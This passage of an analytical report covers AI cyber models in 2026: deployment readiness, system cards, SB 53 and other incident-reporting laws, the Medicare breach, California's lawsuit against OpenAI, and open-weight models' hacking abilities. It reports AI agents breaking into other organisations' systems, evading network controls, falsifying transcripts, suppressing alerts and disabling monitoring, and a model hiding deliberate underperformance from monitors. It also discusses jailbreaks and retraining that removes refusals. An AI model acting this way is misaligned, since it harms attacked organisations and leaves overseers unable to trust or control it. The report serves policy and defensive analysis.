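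The group needs a plan in case its model stops working halfway through a test. It keeps its findings, exploits and patches in its own systems, so that a person or another model can continue the work. Its programmers practise fixing flaws without Astra, and it knows which outside firm it would call for help. It tries a model from another developer on the test copy in advance. The new model needs its own approval, permissions and trial period, because Astra's good behaviour is little evidence of how another model will behave.

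If the model becomes unavailable while the group is looking for new flaws, the group can postpone the search. But if it has already found a serious flaw in the live portal, it has to finish the patch without the model or take the affected page offline.

### Whether admission shows readiness

In a TechRadar opinion piece, *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) argues that admission to a vendor's programme doesn't make an organisation ready to use cyber AI. OpenAI's own documentation supports this, stating that trusted access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". The hospital group could pass every identity check and then run Astra on a computer connected to its live patient records.

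OpenAI may ask applicants about their cybersecurity capabilities, and it verifies an organisation's security setup before granting access to GPT-6 Cyber. Requests to that model must also come from approved network addresses. These checks make a stolen account less likely, but they don't establish whether the hospital group's sandbox works or whether anyone reads its alerts at weekends.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen Kale's case. OpenAI and Anthropic knew their models better than any customer could, and both still let agents reach other organisations' systems during tests. A hospital group is unlikely to do better just because one of these companies has approved its application. Nobody has published a comparison of incidents at well-prepared and poorly prepared members, so the size of the difference is not yet known.

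The hospital group can test its readiness before the first real run. Its staff plant a fake password in the test copy, along with an empty, off-limits server. A tester then imitates a straying agent by using the password to try to reach the server. The network should block the attempt, the logs should record it, and whoever is on duty should receive the alert and cut the connection within minutes. If any of this fails, the group should fix it before giving Astra the task, or hire a security firm that already has such an environment.

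## Recording the decision and reporting incidents

When the hospital group tests its patient portal with GPT-6 Astra, it relies on OpenAI's judgement that the model was safe enough to release. The group can't repeat OpenAI's tests, so it has to assess that judgement from what OpenAI publishes. The main source is the system card, where a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

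### What a reader needs to judge a release

A reader of the release decision needs to know whether the model reached the capability threshold, which harms the developer planned for (the threat model), how the safeguards performed in tests, and which risks remain. The reader also needs to know who approved the release, because those people may be responsible for revenue as well as safety.

The record should also state what would reverse the decision. A company can agree on this more calmly before launch than when millions of customers depend on the model. For example, a developer might write that it will suspend exploit work for everyone if a jailbreak preserves more than half of the model's ExploitBench score and staff can't block it within 48 hours. Outsiders could later check whether the company did so.

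The table compares these needs with what OpenAI published about Astra.

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI published | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold result | A Critical rating for cybersecurity, benchmark scores and two long attack runs | The names of the targets and the exploits |
| Threat model | Misuse and unauthorised action by the model, with three cyber catastrophe scenarios | The detailed biology scenarios, which only selected outsiders saw |
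| Safeguard tests | Refusal rates, monitor tests and the findings of four outside firms | How many new jailbreaks OpenAI's own search found |
| Remaining risks | Monitors may miss harm or react too late, and Astra can hide deliberate underperformance | Details that would help attackers |
| Approval | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided | The full report they relied on |
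| Grounds for reversal | Continued testing and a team that responds to new jailbreaks | Whether the approval came with conditions |

The three cyber scenarios are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. Readers can use them to help judge whether the safeguard tests covered the right dangers.

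Before the release, OpenAI promised to be open about the remaining risks, and the card contains some unflattering results. For example, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught only 2.1% of the cases in which Astra followed instructions to secretly underperform on a coding test. OpenAI also discloses there that the UK AISI did not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

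The card's safeguards section summarises the internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI keeps private because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep exploit details and classifier rules secret, but an attacker would gain little from learning whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group objected, or what would make OpenAI withdraw the model.

Outsiders therefore have to trust that the summary fairly represents the report. An independent reviewer could read both under a confidentiality agreement and publish an opinion on whether anything important is missing from the summary. METR did similar work on the Hugging Face break-in.

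### Binding duties and voluntary promises

California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Ziosi notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

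The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The California column uses the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York column includes the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on when she signed the act in December 2025, and the EU column follows the act as adopted in 2024. Developers should check all three for later changes.

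| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Companies | Most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The same revenue threshold | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
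| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, while California's maximum fine for a single violation is less than an hour of that developer's revenue.

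Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer doesn't have to include who approved the release or what would reverse the decision. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

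Some duties also apply before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The company still chooses the thresholds, so a vague framework is legally safer for it than a precise one. For example, the attorney general would struggle to prove that OpenAI had misjudged whether Astra could attack "many" hardened systems.

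The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the act in another way. The code also sets firmer deadlines than the act. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

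### Incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover

SB 53's reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
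- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke this

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's disclosure rules. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to applying, since agents evaded OpenAI's network controls and falsified parts of some transcripts. However, a lawyer could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

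On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition is much better for cyber incidents because it doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt.

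### The Medicare breach

OpenAI already knew of another case that seems to fit its proposed definition. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

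OpenAI's security team found the incident while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, the team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

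That makes at most 54 days to discover the breach, at least 29 more to report it and nine for the news to reach the top of the government:

54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days

The 54 days are partly understandable because OpenAI had to find one incident among billions of runs, although better monitoring might have caught it in June. The 29 days are harder to defend. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to confirm what had happened, but someone else could still have used the flaw in the portal. Nine days into this period, the company publicly asked California for stricter rules on such incidents.

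OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept access to the server. It offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide evidence. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no one's personal information was believed to have been exposed. But he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026).

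OpenAI should have telephoned the agency's security team and Australia's national cyber authorities in addition to emailing a public inbox. A public inbox may be the right place for a researcher to report a possible flaw, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already broken in.

SB 53 would probably not have helped, because the breach caused no deaths or injuries and incident reports under the law go to California's emergency office, not to the organisation the model attacked. If a rule had required developers to tell the victim within 72 hours of discovering unauthorised access, Services Australia would have been told by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it was.

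### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In November, California alleged in a complaint that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

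If those figures are right, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the incidents. Readers can't tell whether it withheld the most serious ones, because they don't know how it chose which cases to publish. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, and some may have involved flaws that the affected organisations hadn't yet fixed.

A count of incidents is also a poor way to compare developers. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs, while OpenAI searched billions of runs, including training runs. A developer that never searches its records will have no incidents to report. To make the counts comparable, developers would need to report how many runs they searched, how they searched them and what they counted as an incident.

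SB 53 won't fill this gap soon. Incident reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but the summary will combine the reports, omit names, and cover only incidents that meet the law's narrow definition.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. The suit relies on the state's rules against public nuisances and on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent and unfair business practices.

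Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The orders could matter more than the fines, because the court would have to find 400 violations by one entity to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

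Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. But their incidents don't resolve the allegation that OpenAI's public promises about safety were misleading. To decide that, the court will have to compare what OpenAI said with what its staff knew, including the staff who saw the June alert and let the test continue.

The suit may also convince developers that it is safer to make fewer voluntary disclosures, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including its admission that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A legal duty to report would weaken the incentive to keep quiet, because staying silent would also carry a penalty.

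### What California may require next

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans after the incidents with AI agents, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out two days after the lawsuit. They include wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during training as well as at release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Developers don't have to follow these proposals yet.

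Newsom has already signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If the state also makes independent testing mandatory, such an auditor could compare a public system card with the internal safeguards report behind it. The auditor would need access to the full report and the freedom to publish an unfavourable opinion.

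## Whether restrictions work when attackers have other models

If Claude Fable 5 refuses to help a thief, the thief can download another company's model and run it on rented computers, where no classifier screens requests and nobody can close the account. If that model writes the same script for stealing patients' records, Fable 5's safeguards have slowed honest users down without protecting any clinics. This is the most serious objection to careful release, and its strength depends largely on how much less capable the downloadable models are than the restricted ones.

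### The lag in cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so the closed models it matched date from about January or February, before Mythos Preview. An attacker with only open-weight models would still have lacked the jump in exploit-building ability that led Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back.

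The lag may be shorter for finding flaws. The version of Epoch's cyber index that Ho used in June combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested how well a model builds exploits. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). However, Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score.

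The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, based on the older GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch's figure in October was higher, but Epoch used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The institute cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

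Open models are cheaper too. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker can therefore try twice with GLM-5.2 for less than the cost of one try with Opus 4.6, which makes up for some of the difference in skill.

A weaker model may also be good enough when somebody else has already found the flaw. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox become public in the source code before users receive the update. In an Epoch AI study published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. The two counts aren't comparable, but GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was doing the same kind of work within months of Mythos Preview's limited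 release. Mozilla can protect Firefox users from such exploits by shipping updates sooner, but withholding Mythos Preview doesn't stop attackers from using GLM-5.3.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on its servers on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

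The first test was ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Both scores were lower than the one Anthropic had measured for Opus 4.8, which was already on sale to the public, although the set-ups may have differed.

The institutes then tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step simulated network attack that the UK institute had used for Mythos Preview. The network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

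| | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

On average, Kimi K3 was far behind. But its one complete attack came only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish this simulation. The lag therefore looks shorter if we compare the models' best attempts instead of their averages, and a patient attacker may care more about the best attempt.

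These samples are small, so one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. That score is less certain than those of the other models, which were tested on more kinds of tasks.

The simulation is also easier than a real attack. It has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and deliberately includes a path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. A clinic with no security staff may well have such a network.

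The table overstates the practical gap in one respect. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the institutes tested the closed models with safeguards switched off, unlike the versions the public gets. Kimi K3's safeguards were on and didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker without vetted access therefore has to choose between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that usually refuses.

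### What open-weight developers can still do

A developer that publishes weights gives up monitoring, bans and recalls, but it still has choices before the release and some influence afterwards.

**Testing before release.** The assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot had promised to release the weights, so outside evaluators can produce a useful result in about a week. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed. Such a test protects people only if the developer has decided beforehand which result would make it delay or cancel the release.

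Attackers can retrain a model they have downloaded, so its developer should test retrained versions too. Red-teamers train a copy to stop refusing requests and to get better at security tasks, then measure its ability again. The UK AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models in its July comparison, and says its results probably understate their ability slightly. Retraining could improve the models' performance further.

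**Filtering training data.** Developers can remove malware, stolen passwords and exploit code from a model's training data. Zhuo and colleagues argue that this doesn't address the main source of the risk, because a model that programs and reasons well can work out an attack it has never seen. An agent with web access can also look up what its developer left out. This is an argument rather than a test result, but it fits Anthropic's account that Mythos Preview's security skill came from general ability. Developers do have some control over these skills, since Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and could have chosen not to.

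Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to find flaws and write some patches, but software companies take 63 days on average to fix a flaw, so most users would still have been exposed when the weights came out.

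**Safeguards at hosting companies.** Many people who use open weights rent access to a copy that someone else runs, because the largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, which would take 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A hosting company can check its customers, run classifiers and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. But an attacker can look for a host that does none of this, and smaller models are easier to run privately. GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes at half a byte each.

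### How well built-in safeguards hold

The safeguards that remain once a model's weights are released are mostly refusals that the developer trained into it. In recent evaluations, these refusals were often missing or weak, which left little to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused the UK institute's tasks, but it complied when asked a few more times.

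Where refusals are stronger, retraining can weaken them. The UK AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, and Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small amount of retraining undid it. Neither paper measures how much effort retraining the newest models would take, so a developer that put more work into durable refusals might delay attackers. But an organisation planning its defences should assume that a capable attacker has a model that doesn't refuse.

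### Saxe's case for wide access

Security researcher Saxe (2026) concludes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that developers should make their models' strongest cyber abilities widely available on their own servers, monitor use and respond quickly to abuse. He wrote this on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned from its suspension.

Saxe argues that attackers don't need the restricted models. They can take an open model that is a few months behind, remove its refusals and train it further for hacking. The result may suit them better than a closed model, where specialists watch for attackers and block them. Restrictions therefore mainly affect defenders, who would use the closed models openly.

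He also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. A skilled team of attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what that team can do. He points out that criminals have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years, and the tools haven't transformed how they work.

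Saxe's claim that attackers will avoid closed models is only partly right. The spies and criminals in Anthropic's September report used the company's older public models, some of them for weeks. His optimism about defenders is also open to doubt. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital can't risk letting its own AI agent crash its booking system, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes it can move on to another target.

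Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He fears that otherwise much of the democratic world will run its servers with models that China influences, which he considers more dangerous than helping some attackers. That may be a good argument about supply chains, but it conflicts with his case for monitoring, because nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own machines.

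The main reply to Saxe is that a delay of several months is worth having if defenders use it. Mozilla did. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months:

420 / 14 = 30 fixes a month before, and 423 / 30 = 14 times that rate in April

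In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If Mozilla ships a fix for a flaw before then, those models can't exploit that flaw in an updated browser.

But a head start helps much less if maintainers can't keep up, and by November they had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Saxe is right that restricting a model doesn't fix any flaws. His argument is strongest for finding and patching flaws, which Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Blue tier already allow to varying degrees. It is weaker for building exploits against hardened software, where closed models still have a clear lead and a public release would give attackers an ability they lack.

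### Attacks since September

Saxe wrote in July that the crisis others had predicted hadn't arrived. At the start of November, UK officials were seeing far more vulnerabilities but no matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But on 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

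*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blames the rise on freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are ready-made harnesses for AI agents. Resellers sell access to a model through accounts they control, so the developer sees the reseller's account but not the attacker using it.

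The objection is stronger if most attackers use open models, because tighter rules at OpenAI or Anthropic will hardly affect them. If most buy resold access, the developers can do more, by detecting shared accounts and making stolen keys harder to use. The centre mentions both sources, but Martin's article doesn't give the share of attackers who use either.

The centre also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attackers' agents search exhaustively, cost little and are noisy, which helps defenders detect them. Woodward and Rogoyski had similarly observed in August that the known AI campaigns relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

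The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December of campaigns that had targeted several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The warning centres on ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing. The FBI's earlier alert on ARTEX, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that in some intrusions attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

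ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool once people have copies. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Of the 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels found between June and late November, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. The FBI doesn't say how many attacks there were. The US cyber defence agency CISA says only that it has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, as Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

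Japan has better data. The table shows how many reports of unauthorised access arrived each day, calculated from the privacy regulator's figures reported in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
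| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about five times September's and 15 times the previous year's. The true number is probably higher, because the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies. But one break-in can produce many reports. If thieves break into a supplier that serves 50 shops, all 50 may have to report it. A headline of 6 December, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests this may have happened.

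It is also unclear which AI abilities drove the rise. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com analysis, says AI tools powered many of the attacks. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the rise to AI translation, which has made Japanese companies easier targets for foreign hackers. If that is the main cause, restrictions on exploit-building wouldn't have prevented the rise, since almost any chatbot can write good Japanese.

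### Failed restrictions or a smaller wave

Attack counts alone can't show whether restrictions work, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without them. Suppose that attacks on clinics rise from 100 a month to 300 after developers restrict their strongest models. The restrictions prevented half the attacks if there would otherwise have been 600 a month, but none if there would have been 300 anyway. The clinics' records would look the same in both cases.

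Investigators could still learn more about whether the restrictions worked by recording which model each attacker used and how the attacker got it. Many attacks through jailbroken or resold versions of Fable 5 or Astra would be direct evidence that the restrictions had failed. A wave of new exploits for hardened browsers and operating systems would also be direct evidence of failure, if open models at the time could not have produced them. Attacks that rely on old passwords and missing patches are harder to interpret, because the restrictions may have kept better tools from these attackers, or the attackers may never have needed them.

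If exploits of a certain difficulty became common only after an open model could build them, that timing would also suggest that restricting closed models had delayed attacks. To find out whether defenders used the delay, researchers could compare the number of successful break-ins at organisations that had early access with the number at similar organisations that didn't.

The public figures from this autumn can't support any of these comparisons. The Japanese totals don't separate attacks by model, and the British and American warnings don't give the number of attacks. Anthropic's finding that nobody had used Fable or Mythos for malicious cyber activity fits both explanations, because its safeguards may have stopped attackers altogether or led them to use other models. Too many things also changed at once to separate their effects. ARTEX appeared in July, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights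 after its August announcement, OpenAI released Astra in September, and a record number of patches gave attackers more flaws to work from. Organisations that had read about AI attacks may also have looked harder for break-ins and reported more of them.
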